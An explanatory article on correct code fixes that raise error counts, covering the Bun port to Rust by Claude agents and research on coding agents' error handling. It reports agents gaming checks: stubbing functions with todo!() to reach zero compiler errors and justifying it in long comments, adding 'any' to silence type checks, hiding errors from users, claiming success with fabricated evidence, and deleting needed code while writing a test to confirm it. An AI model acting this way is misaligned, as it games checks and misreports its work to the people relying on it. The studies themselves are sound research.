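# Correct fixes that raise the error count first, and how coding agents handle them

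## How a correct fix can raise the error count

Programmers rely on automatic tools to find mistakes in code. A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and reports whatever it cannot translate. A type checker checks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number, without running the program. A linter checks for suspicious or untidy patterns. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The error count is the number of errors that such a tool reports at a given moment.

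*Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) describes AI coding agents as tools that read compiler output and revise code over several rounds. A falling error count usually means progress, but some correct repairs raise the count. A fault can stop a check partway through a program. Once someone repairs the fault, the check continues into code it had not examined before and may report new errors there. In the port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, one repair revealed 16,000 compiler errors. An agent that judges repairs by the error count alone could take such a repair for a mistake and undo it.

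### Reports and faults

A fault is something wrong in the code, and a report is a line that a tool prints. A tool can print more reports than there are faults, or fewer.

One fault often produces several error messages. DePaul University's teaching page *Compilation Errors* advises students to fix only the first error, or at most the first two, before compiling again, and notes that a missing semicolon usually shows up as an error on the next statement. *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (2019) found about 250 kinds of error in student programs, occurring in more than 6,700 different groups. It worked with groups rather than single errors because the errors that occur together describe the underlying bug better than any one of them. The reported location can also mislead. Krishnamurthi and Flatt planted one type error in each of 60 small programs, and in 21 of them the checker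 pointed to the wrong line, up to 44 lines away.

Code also contains faults that the current checks do not report. These faults are hidden debt, and even well-studied programs have many of them. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from Java projects, which researchers use because each entry isolates one fault and the tests that expose it. An, Yoon and Yoo (2021), in *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J*, ran the fault-exposing tests from some versions on others and found that 311 of 326 versions contained between two and 24 faults. The extra faults had gone unreported because nobody had run the right tests on those versions.

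A masked error is an existing error that goes unreported because another fault stops the check from reaching it. Testing researchers have long known of a related effect, in which one fault conceals the wrong behaviour of another. The 2016 survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* cites experiments in which Debroy and Wong found interference between simultaneous faults in 67% of the programs they assessed. That figure includes faults that made others easier to see, so it is not a rate of masking.

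### Checks that stop early

Compilers work in phases. The first, parsing, turns text into a structure of statements and expressions. Later phases work out what each name refers to, check types, apply further rules and generate machine code. Each phase needs the output of the one before, and the type checker can't meaningfully check a broken structure. Many compilers therefore stop at the end of a phase that found errors.

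The type checker mypy, for the language Python, shows the effect in a few lines. One case in mypy's *fine grained blockers*, a file from its own test suite, uses two source files:

```python
# a.py
x x

# b.py
import a
a.f()
1()
```

There are three faults here. The line in `a.py` is not valid Python, `b.py` calls a function `f` that `a.py` does not define, and the last line tries to call the number 1 as if it were a function. The expected report has one error:

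```
a.py:1: error: Invalid syntax
```

Deleting the stray line from `a.py` should produce a report with two errors, both in `b.py`: the missing `f` on line 2 and the attempt to call a number on line 3.

The deletion is a revealing fix, a correct change that raises the error count by exposing masked errors. It cut the program's faults from three to two but raised the count from one to two. The syntax error was already in place when both faults in `b.py` appeared, and the count did not change at that point. Anyone who watched only the count would think the faults began with the repair. mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* classes most syntax errors as blocking errors, which a programmer cannot silence with a comment.

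Language designers disagree about how early a compiler should stop after finding errors. Go's compiler already stopped after parsing if it found syntax errors. In *cmd/compile*, mdempsky (2017) proposed that it also stop after type checking, because the later stages did not expect invalid code and misbehaved on it. The compiler was changed to do this in 2018. A user on the forum of Fantom (2010), a smaller language, had declared a variable as an integer, given it a list, and then used it as a list. The compiler reported an error only on the later line. When the user commented that line out, the compiler reported the mistaken declaration. A developer explained that the compiler runs each step and stops if the step found errors.

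Rust's developers have instead tried to make the compiler report more errors at once. In 2023 it still skipped its lints (linter-style checks) whenever it had found other errors. In *Report all lints, even if other errors already occurred*, oli-obk (2023) wanted to spare users the surprise of "I fixed all the errors, now I'm getting new ones". A year later, in *Continue to borrowck even if there were previous errors*, oli-obk (2024) extended the approach to borrow checking, the phase that enforces Rust's rules on who may use a piece of memory and when. The compiler still skips that phase for any individual item, such as a function, that already contains errors, so one error can still hide others in the same item. However, a compiler that continues after an error has to guess what the programmer meant, and a wrong guess produces spurious errors. A post in Rust Internals' *Custom Cargo Command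 to Show Only Errors (Avoid Setting RustFLAGS Every Time)* (2026) accepts the alternative of silencing later errors, even though some of them may be errors the user wanted to see.

### Missing modules, silenced checks and stricter settings

One error can mask others even when the check runs to the end. When mypy cannot find a module (a file of code) that a program imports, it continues with a placeholder type named `Any`, which permits every operation. According to mypy's documentation, a call to any function in the missing module then passes and its result is also `Any`, so errors in code that uses the result can be hidden too. Restoring the file clears one report per import and exposes all the wrong calls that its absence hid, however many there are.

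A circular dependency, in which two modules import each other, can also hide errors when the program runs. Python may fail with an import error while loading them, and a test that needs either module then fails before it checks anything. The faults that test would have caught stay hidden until someone removes the circular dependency.

People also suppress errors on purpose, removing the error report but not the fault. They might stub a function (replace its body with a placeholder that does nothing useful) or switch off a check. In mypy, a comment on the import line can silence the error for a missing module, and the module stays `Any`. A test in mypy's *fine grained modules* shows the effect. With missing-import errors switched off, a file that calls `f(1)` from an absent module produces no errors. Adding the module, in which `f` takes no arguments, raises the count from zero to one, though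 the code is no worse.

Developers can suppress errors by accident. *Call gatherDiagnostics to perform syntax/semantic/type checks*, a code change to the widely used build tool Bazel, repaired a refactoring that had dropped the error checks for TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript. Without those checks, faulty code had compiled without reported errors. The tests that would have caught the omission had also been accidentally disabled, and the same change restored them. Re-enabling a skipped test is the simplest way to turn hidden problems into reported errors, since the program itself does not change.

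Stricter settings work in much the same way. By default, mypy does not check the body of a function that has no type annotations, which declare the kinds of values the function takes and returns. Mypy's *Common issues and solutions* warns that even an attempt to add a number to a piece of text goes unreported there until the programmer adds annotations or turns on a flag for checking unannotated code. Some strict options are closer to coding conventions. One option in mypy's *Error codes for optional checks* makes the checker reject the bare type `list` and require a more specific type such as `list[int]`. A jump in the count after turning on that option is little evidence of bugs, so even a newly revealed report needs to be examined before anyone calls it a fault.

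Display limits can also hide changes in the error count. Microchip's *Max Errors Option* describes a compiler in which each program stops after 20 error messages by default. With a limit like that, a rise from 25 errors to 400 looks like no change.

### Counts and pass rates

The number of compiler errors has no fixed limit. It depends on how much code the compiler checks, so a fix that lets the compiler check a large new region of code can multiply the number of errors.

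A pass rate over a fixed set of tests behaves differently, because it falls only when more tests start failing than start passing. Suppose a suite has 50 tests and 40 of them fail because a module does not load. The pass rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. After someone repairs the module, 15 of the 40 pass and the other 25 still fail, each because of a separate problem that the broken module had hidden. A log that had listed the broken module as a single error now lists 25 errors. The pass rate still rises to 50%, because those 25 tests were already failing.

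This protection holds only while the set of tests is fixed. If the team enables 50 skipped tests and all of them fail, the rate drops from 50% to 25% although no test has changed from pass to fail. In a compiled language, no test runs until the program builds, so the pass rate can stay at zero through hours of sound repair work, while the error count is still informative.

### Telling a revealing fix from a regression

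A regression, a change that breaks something that worked before, can raise the error count just as a revealing fix does. It can also lower the count. In another test case in *fine grained blockers*, mypy reports two errors, then only one after an edit introduces a syntax error. The direction of the count therefore doesn't show whether a change was a fix or a regression.

A new error in a file that the change did not touch may be an old fault, but the change may also have caused it. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing compilation errors, lists among the task's difficulties that a fix which looks correct locally may introduce new errors elsewhere. Whether the earlier check had reached the failing code is better evidence than the error's location. If the check had examined a line and found nothing wrong, and the line now fails, the change probably broke something. If the check never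 got that far, the fault may be old.

Repairing the blocking fault in a different valid way can often confirm that the new errors were already there but masked, since masked errors should appear under any correct repair. *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis and Mehrotra, 2023) gives an example in which the repair itself caused the new error. A language model changed the type of value a function returned and stored, and the compiler then reported that the table holding those values had the wrong type. The table's declaration had been correct before the change, so the repair was unfinished and had not exposed a hidden fault. The paper's tool finds new errors by subtracting the reports before a change from those after it, matching them by error code, message and file. This is a sensible way to find new reports, but it doesn't show whether the underlying faults are new or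 were previously hidden.

Tests give stronger evidence. A test that passed just before a change and fails just after it usually indicates a regression, though a few tests pass for bad reasons. For example, a test that expects a call to fail will also pass when the whole module is broken. A test that could not run before the change is harder to interpret. *Byam* (2025) used language models to repair projects that had stopped compiling after an update to a library they depend on. Some repaired projects compiled and then failed their tests. *Byam* suggests that either the model's new code was wrong or untouched parts of the project were now using a library that behaved differently. In the second case, the library update caused the regression and the compile repair only revealed it. Whether such a failure counts as a regression from the repair therefore depends on which earlier version the repaired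 project is compared with.

Experimenters often design their studies to avoid this ambiguity. Krishnamurthi and Flatt allowed only one fault per program because several faults make it harder to tell whether an agent is making progress. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (2021) built programs with several faults but excluded those in which other faults entirely masked one of them. These choices were reasonable for what the two studies measured, but they mean that neither study gives much evidence of how anyone handles a fix that reveals more errors.

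### A small repair as an example

A project might have five files that import a module named `billing`. Someone has saved the module under the wrong name, so the checker reports five errors, one per import. The project also contains 40 wrong calls to `billing` that the checker cannot detect. It has 41 faults in total, counting the 40 wrong calls and the wrong module name.

The correct fix starts with renaming the file. This removes the five import errors, but 40 new errors appear. Four more changes then clear ten errors each. An agent could instead suppress the import errors by creating a stub named `billing` that accepts every call and does nothing.

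| Changes made | Honest path: errors reported | Honest path: faults left | Suppression path: errors reported | Suppression path: faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 41 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 41 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | | |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | | |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | | |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | | |

After one change, the project with the correct fix shows eight times as many errors as it started with, while the stubbed project looks finished. But the stubbed project no longer bills anyone, which a test might catch if there is one. Krishnamurthi and Flatt found in an early version of their experiment that agents appeared to succeed with meaningless edits because no test exercised the code they had changed. The researchers then required every planted fault to make at least five tests fail.

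Which path an agent takes depends partly on its training and partly on its harness. The agent here is a language model that works in steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and controls which changes are kept. In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, an open-source program named aider handled much of this. It passed the model a prompt, applied the model's edit, ran the checks and returned the result. Errors can stay hidden if the harness doesn't require a check. *Trellis* (2026) found that among coding attempts that ended with compiler errors, 17 to 38% had at least one in a file that the agent never compiled after introducing the error.

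In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and the training process makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. The agent's policy is how probable each possible next action is in a given situation. A reward is the numerical score that the training process assigns to what the agent did. An outcome reward is given only for the final result, such as a program that passes all its tests. A progress reward is given during the task for an improvement in some measure, and the error count is an obvious candidate.

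Training multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step the reward is in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81. Reaching zero errors takes five changes on the honest path and one on the suppression path.

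## The Bun port: one repair revealed 16,000 compiler errors

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory manually. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes, and in May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate all of Bun into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work stage by stage and provides the clearest documented case of a revealing fix made with agents.

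The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. The agents were instances of Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly a pre-release version called Claude Fable 5. Sumner ran them in about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop that took a task from a list, had one agent do it, had others review the result, and then applied their comments. Up to 64 instances worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

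### Translating first, compiling later

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026) reproduces the guide's opening. In the first phase, agents were to draft a Rust file next to each Zig file, and the draft "does not need to compile". A later phase would make the code compile one crate (Rust's unit of compilation) at a time. Agents were to leave a marked note instead of guessing when they could not translate something with confidence.

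A trial on three files went well. The full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared a copy of the code. One ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another brought the changes back, and an agent then ran a hard reset, which discards uncommitted work. Sumner banned those commands, along with `cargo` (Rust's build tool) and anything else slow, so the agents translated the code without compiling it. Two reviewing agents read every line before it was accepted, but Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet" when the draft was finished.

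The plan therefore accepted from the start that the new code would contain many undetected errors. Nobody had an error count for it, and a low count would not have been evidence that the code was correct.

### Why breaking the cycles exposed the errors

All of Bun's Zig code compiled as one unit, so any file could use any other. Sumner wanted about 100 crates in the Rust version, because smaller crates compile faster. Rust allows circular references between files in the same crate but not between crates, because Cargo has to process a crate after the crates it depends on. If a networking crate uses a type from a JavaScript crate, and the JavaScript crate uses a function from the networking crate, neither can go first. Cargo reports the cycle and stops before the compiler checks either crate.

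Sumner had tried to untangle the Zig code just before the port, but not thoroughly enough. One workflow now decided where each piece of tangled code belonged and recorded the decisions, and a second workflow moved the code. This one repair was a large reorganisation, and after it the compiler could reach code it had never examined and reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's replay of the work starts from that figure at 12:40 a.m. on 6 May.

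Some later accounts give a smaller number. Gergely writes "~1,600" in a heading in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, but the passage below it quotes Sumner's figure of 16,000.

Most of the 16,000 errors were probably masked errors in the strict sense, since the agents had written the faulty code before anyone broke the cycles. But moving code from one crate to another breaks references to it, so the reorganisation may have caused some of the errors, and Sumner gives no breakdown. There may also have been fewer than 16,000 separate faults. Sumner had already mentioned the figure in May, posting as Jarred on the forum Hacker News, and a reader there asked how many of the errors were independent, since one mistake about how long a reference stays valid can affect every function that uses it. Sumner's replay covers 1,610 commits (saved sets of changes), or about one for every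 ten errors. That could be because many errors cascaded from the same faults, or because the agents fixed several separate errors before saving.

The figure may also have been too low. Cargo normally cannot check a crate until the crates it depends on pass, so errors in one crate can hide errors in the crates that depend on it.

The size of the jump in errors was a poor predictor of whether the port would succeed. When the count was above 16,000, Bun could not print its own version number, but eight days after the replay started, it passed its test suite on every platform.

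### Errors as a work queue

Sumner treated the errors as a list of jobs. For each crate, a workflow ran `cargo check`, which looks for errors without building a runnable program. The workflow then grouped the errors by file and saved them. The 64 agents worked in 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent fixed a batch of errors, two reviewed the changes and one applied the reviewers' corrections. According to Gergely, the agents worked through the errors from midnight until about 11:30 am, while the Bun team slept.

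The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the fixer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. This mattered because code can compile and still be faulty. One reviewer caught a mistake in a change that compiled cleanly. An agent had passed a piece of memory to a library that would close it a little later, but Rust would have freed the memory before then. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time.

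The compiler check ran only at the start because Sumner wanted to keep the agents from getting in each other's way. This may also have made them less likely to undo correct fixes, though that is an inference and nobody tested it. An agent that reruns the compiler after every edit has a reason to undo a correct fix if the error total jumps, as in the `billing` example. Bun's fixers worked from a list drawn up before they began and saw no running total. If a fix exposed more errors, these would appear in a later list as ordinary work, without counting against that fix.

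The arrangement also meant that a fixer could not confirm that its own change compiled, and that any error it introduced would turn up later looking like any other item on the list. Sumner had decided to break the cycles whatever happened to the error count, and the fixers had no running total to react to. The port therefore shows that a harness can get past a huge jump in errors, but not what an agent would do if it watched the jump happen and could choose to reverse it.

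The error count still mattered at the end of a phase. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) is an outside analysis of the workflow files and merged code. It relied on AI research agents, so its details deserve some caution. It describes repair loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds, and a phase that ended when `cargo check` reported no errors across the whole project. Some modules had been "gated", which in Rust usually means that the compiler skips them, and turning one back on can expose whatever errors it contains. The phase automatically failed if an agent switched a module off again, which would have been the easiest way to reverse a revealing fix.

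### The stubbing episode

A phase that ends at zero errors can also end with the faults still in place. Sumner reports that Claude took the instruction to get all the crates to compile as permission to stub out the functions that had compilation errors. In Rust this takes one line:

```rust
fn send_invoice(order: &Order) -> Receipt {
    todo!()
}
```

The compiler accepts `todo!()` in place of any function body, but the program crashes if it reaches that line. For example, replacing the body of a hypothetical invoicing function with `todo!()` would clear every compiler error in the replaced code, but the program would crash instead of sending an invoice. The agents had done what the instruction literally asked for. They also began defending their workarounds in comments that Sumner calls "suspiciously long".

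Sumner responded by changing the reviewers' instructions. If a workaround needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, the reviewers were to conclude that "the code is wrong" and reject the change. Sumner reports that the stubs and long comments stopped appearing a few hours after this one edit.

The rule takes little effort to apply, and a reviewer can check it from the changed lines alone. But Sumner doesn't say how many stubs there were before or after. The rule also targets the comment excusing a stub, not the stub itself, so an agent could in principle satisfy it by leaving the comment out. Any drop in stubs may also be partly due to the reviewers' general instruction to look for reasons why the code did not work.

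The workflows had an approved form of stub, a `todo!` labelled with the missing piece that blocked the work. An outside check by michaellady found none of these in the merged code. Labelled stubs are less dangerous than silent ones because a simple text search finds them. However, the check did not cover stubs without the label, and at least one placeholder of another kind survived.

Bun keeps long file names in a table that grows in blocks. Each block had 2,048 entries in the Zig version, but an agent had set the block size to 64 in the Rust version. Its comment called the number a "nonzero stand-in" until a later phase supplied the real one, which never happened. The change cut the maximum number of stored names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit and crashed. The agent had flagged the gap, much as the porting guide instructed, but the number was valid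 Rust, so the compiler reported no error for it. Reviews and tests also failed to catch the placeholder.

### From compiling to passing the tests

Once `cargo check` passed, the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, reported errors. With those fixed, Bun crashed on startup. Another workflow went through Bun's commands one by one, saved the details of each crash and gave them to agents to fix. The agents couldn't run any tests until `bun test` worked. They then started with batches of about 100 randomly chosen test files.

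The full suite then ran on the project's build servers, where the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days. A day and a half later, every test passed on Linux. Windows was the last platform to pass every test, on 11 May. Several platforms then failed intermittently until a build on 14 May passed on all six. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the port that day.

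These falling numbers are better evidence than a falling compiler count, as long as the tests stayed the same. A Hacker News user, xiphias2, alleged in May that the port had dealt with failing tests by changing them. Sumner replied in the same thread that nobody had deleted a test file, skipped an existing test or removed its assertions (the checks inside a test). The port had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the added lines were new tests. Five new tests were switched off from the start, to record known bugs that the port had not yet fixed.

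Some existing tests did change in substance. They gave Bun data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully, so the depth was raised to 200,000 levels. Sumner's explanation is plausible, and the change made the input harder. michaellady is less comfortable with the change and counts late edits like it as a sign that the team was fitting the tests to the new program. Both readings fit the edit, which is one reason to review changed tests individually when an agent's work depends on them.

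When Sumner merged the port, he did not yet consider it ready for release. Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, arrived in August (Willison, 2026).

### How much the test results prove

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticized the reliance on tests the day after Sumner's post appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed new code when it had missed so many in the Zig version. The post is openly hostile to Sumner, and much of it concerns his conduct as a manager, but the question about the tests doesn't depend on those criticisms.

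A port has to behave like the old program, so the suite mainly needs to detect differences between the two, which partly answers the criticism. It can do that even if it misses bugs that both share. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, notes that the tests were in TypeScript and so could serve as a common standard for both versions. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, because agents reviewed every line and Sumner reports reading a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original. However, michaellady found no approving human review on the merged change.

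Kelley is right about behaviour that no test covers. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed. The compiler had reported none of them. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig's `assert` always runs the operation inside it, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` omits the operation from release builds. The release build that users ran therefore skipped a step that updated the development server's records, although debug builds worked.

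AkitaOnRails, a third party, replied to Kelley the same day with *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which AI models helped to write. It defends Sumner's procedure as serious engineering and credits the review process with catching the memory fault described above. It also warns against crediting Rust alone for Bun's gains in speed and size, because the rewrite changed many things at once.

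The same problem affects any lesson about error counts. Nobody repeated this one project with the compiler available to the fixers, or without the rule about long comments. The queue may have helped, but so may the new model, the reviewers, or Sumner, who watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. The main account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. Bun also had an unusually large test suite, with more than a million assertions, which let the agents find faults that compiling had not exposed. A team with few tests could copy the error queue and reach zero compiler errors, but have no comparable way to find out what the agents had stubbed.

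## How coding agents respond to errors in pull requests and long tasks

In the Bun port, the agents that fixed compiler errors worked from a fixed list and never saw the total rise. Most coding agents run a compiler or tests as they work, so they can see when the error count goes up. Researchers who examined agents' submitted code and run logs have found agents hiding errors, missing them and passing them on to later tasks. There is much less evidence about how agents respond when a correct fix exposes old errors, because none of these studies was designed to measure that.

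### Silencing the type checker

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares pull requests by AI agents with those by people in TypeScript projects, including how often each group added the type `any`.

Like `Any` in mypy, `any` exempts a value from type checking:

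```typescript
function total(order: any) {
  return order.prise * 1.2;
}
```

If the field is called `price`, this function never returns a usable number. The checker would report the misspelling if `order` had a proper type instead of `any`. In a TypeScript version of the `billing` project, the single line `declare module "billing";` would have the same effect as the stub, giving type `any` to everything imported from the missing module.

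Lee and colleagues downloaded a public dataset of more than 38,000 pull requests in October 2025. They used text patterns and then a language model to find the ones that changed types, 545 from agents and 269 from people. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for people's. This ninefold difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

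Pull requests varied widely around these averages. The difference between the two means was only 0.32 times the typical spread, which implies a spread of about six additions per pull request. A minority of pull requests with many additions therefore probably accounts for much of the gap. The agents also differed, with Cursor adding `any` 2.46 times for each time it removed it and Copilot removing it more often than it added it. The agents used more of every advanced type feature in the study, including features that make code safer. Since the study counted additions per pull request and not per line, some of the extra `any` may come from agents writing more type-related code.

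Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that projects may be accumulating technical debt without noticing, although they caution that agents and people may have worked on different tasks. But maintainers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones. The remaining 72% or so of the human pull requests had neither outcome, presumably because they were still open. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 91% of those from people and 52% of those from agents. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers overlook `any`.

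The paper concludes that agents put successful compilation ahead of type safety. That is plausible, but the researchers looked only at submitted changes and did not record which errors, if any, an agent had seen before it wrote `any`. An agent might use `any` in its first draft, before it has run a check and while there is no error report to suppress.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 review. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, which they tested up to November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one pattern, agents wrote just enough error handling to keep an application running. For example, when a request for an AI summary failed in a journal app, the agent's code caught the error and logged it to the developer console, where few users would look, while the screen kept showing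 "Generating…"

Here the agent hid the error from the user, not from the type checker as `any` does. The review documents this pattern but doesn't show how common it is, because it gives no frequencies and no comparison with applications written by people.

### Errors during a run

Logs can show how an agent reacted to an error along the way, which submitted code can't. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark tests only the final state of the machine. The researchers combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. They kept 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, and 610 of those runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and human annotators checked them against the logs and made the final decisions.

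Visible signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. The difference in how agents responded was much larger. They responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

Agents in failed runs may not have ignored errors as often as this suggests. Zhao and colleagues marked the step where each failed run made its decisive mistake (median about 7), the step after which they saw no recovery (about 12), and the step where the first visible sign of failure appeared (about 16). In many failed runs, the first clear sign probably came after the point of no recovery, too late to count. A successful run never passes that point, so its agent has the whole run to respond. The annotators also set these points in hindsight, with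 the full log available. They attributed only 4.1% of the decisive mistakes to an agent continuing despite contrary evidence, and 30.7% to an unchecked assumption.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw its first error message 21 steps later. Earlier error messages would have helped the agent, even though they would have made the run look worse.

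In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence, so a harness can't rely on an agent's own report that the errors are gone. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after the point where recovery had stopped, and was therefore usually a consequence of the failure rather than its cause.

An older study, *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026), found that attempts with a few errors succeeded about as often as attempts with none. It analysed 3,977 attempts by eight agents, dating from October 2024 to January 2025, to resolve real issues in Python projects. The agents resolved 54.4% of issues when the log showed no Python errors, 58.6% when it showed one or two, and 22.6% when it showed more than 20. This is only a correlation, and hard tasks may cause both the errors and the failures. The study also counted errors over a whole run, so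 an agent that uncovered 20 old faults one after another would get the same count as an agent that introduced 20 new ones.

It is also unclear how the command-line study would classify an agent that undid a correct repair as soon as new errors appeared. The agent could count as having responded promptly to an error signal, even though the right response to a revealing fix is to keep the change and work on the errors it exposed.

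### Errors that agents pass on

An error that an agent leaves behind becomes part of the starting code for the next task. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects later work. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from the agents' own version. Five coding systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

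Starting from their own changes instead of the developers' code lowered the agents' success rate on the new task by 5.6 percentage points. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14 points, with agents succeeding 33.6% of the time from the developers' code and 19.6% from their own.

The researchers conclude that agents' earlier code hinders later work mainly because it already fails tests, rather than because it is hard to build on. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's starting code failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with all the tests passing. When the starting code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well with it as with the developers' code. After the researchers removed tasks that an earlier change had already solved, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' own code, with a margin of error that included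 zero.

The agents could not see these tests, so the 1.9% figure shows how rarely they repair faults that nobody has told them about, not how often they refuse to repair faults they can see.

Code that passes its tests can still cause failures later. In one sequence of tasks, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The library's developers had defined the missing names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The developers later added code that relied on those module-wide definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

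*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in newer agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, without being told whether earlier stages had worked. In the stages that followed a failed one, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was the bigger problem.

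These agents could write and run their own tests, and 367 stages ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of those stages, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but in only 23 had it checked by running the same test on the stage's starting code. Keeping a change and blaming the old code is almost the opposite of undoing a correct fix. The agents may often have been right, because 45.2% of all the stages that ended on a failing test still passed the researchers' hidden tests of the new behaviour. But an agent that never checks will excuse regressions it caused as well as failures that reveal older faults.

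If the test could not run on the starting code, its failure there would not be conclusive. The agent would also have to compare the reasons for the two failures.

One run can also repair some things and break others. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put deleted code back into current versions of 34 Python projects, kept 200 cases in which restoring the code made tests fail, and asked seven models to remove it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with every test file passing at the end in 23% of tasks.

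In 113 of the tasks, at least one test file passed at the start, so the researchers could check for regressions. They found regressions in 115 runs, about 15% of the attempts at those tasks. In 72 of those runs, the agent also fixed at least one failing test file. A harness that tracks only the total number of failing files would keep such a change whenever the agent fixed more files than it broke.

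These errors are regressions rather than revealed faults, because the affected files had passed before the agent's edits. An agent's own tests don't always catch them. Kimi K3, for example, deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a passing test to confirm that the method was gone.

### Evidence of agents undoing correct repairs

No published study appears to have tracked the compiler's error count step by step and recorded whether agents undo correct fixes when it rises, though several come close.

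Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming contest problems in each of four languages. They saved and tested every version of each solution to see whether each change improved the results, worsened them or made no difference. They also labelled what the agent did between versions, including when it returned to a solution it had already tried.

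Gemma, a small open model from Google, often went back to earlier code when writing in OCaml, a less common language. Its results stayed the same 1,196 times while some tests were still failing, and in 31% of those cases its code was identical to an earlier attempt. On one problem, it alternated between two versions for several turns. It then identified the specific OCaml error, and the same algorithm compiled and passed every test.

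Some of these reversals may have discarded correct repairs, but the test results can't show which. In 92% of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, the program did not compile, so a correct fix that only got the compiler to the next error would leave the test results unchanged. Even the error count might not help, because OCaml's compiler usually stops at the first type error in a file. The count could stay at one while the agent fixed several errors in turn. Comparing the text and location of the error messages would reveal more.

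The behaviour was also largely confined to Gemma in OCaml, where returning to old code made up 24% of the labelled stretches of work. The share was no more than 3% for any other combination of model and language, and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Those three models solved most of the problems quickly, though, so they had few occasions to go back.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a run in which an agent edited a file, saw tests fail and restored the original version three steps later. Such reversals were more common in runs that did not resolve the issue. But undoing an edit after tests fail is often the right decision because the edit was wrong, and the example doesn't establish whether this edit was wrong.

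*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that repaired failing tests in Meta's code. Engineers often complained that when an intended code change made an outdated test fail, the agent reversed the change or edited the program. The team added a check on how closely a proposed repair matched a reversal of the original change.

Here an agent did respond to worse test results by removing changes that engineers considered correct. However, it had inherited those changes, and its task was to make the test pass, which removing them achieves. The situation is different when an agent has just diagnosed and repaired a blocking fault itself. The complaints also don't show how often the agent made this mistake.

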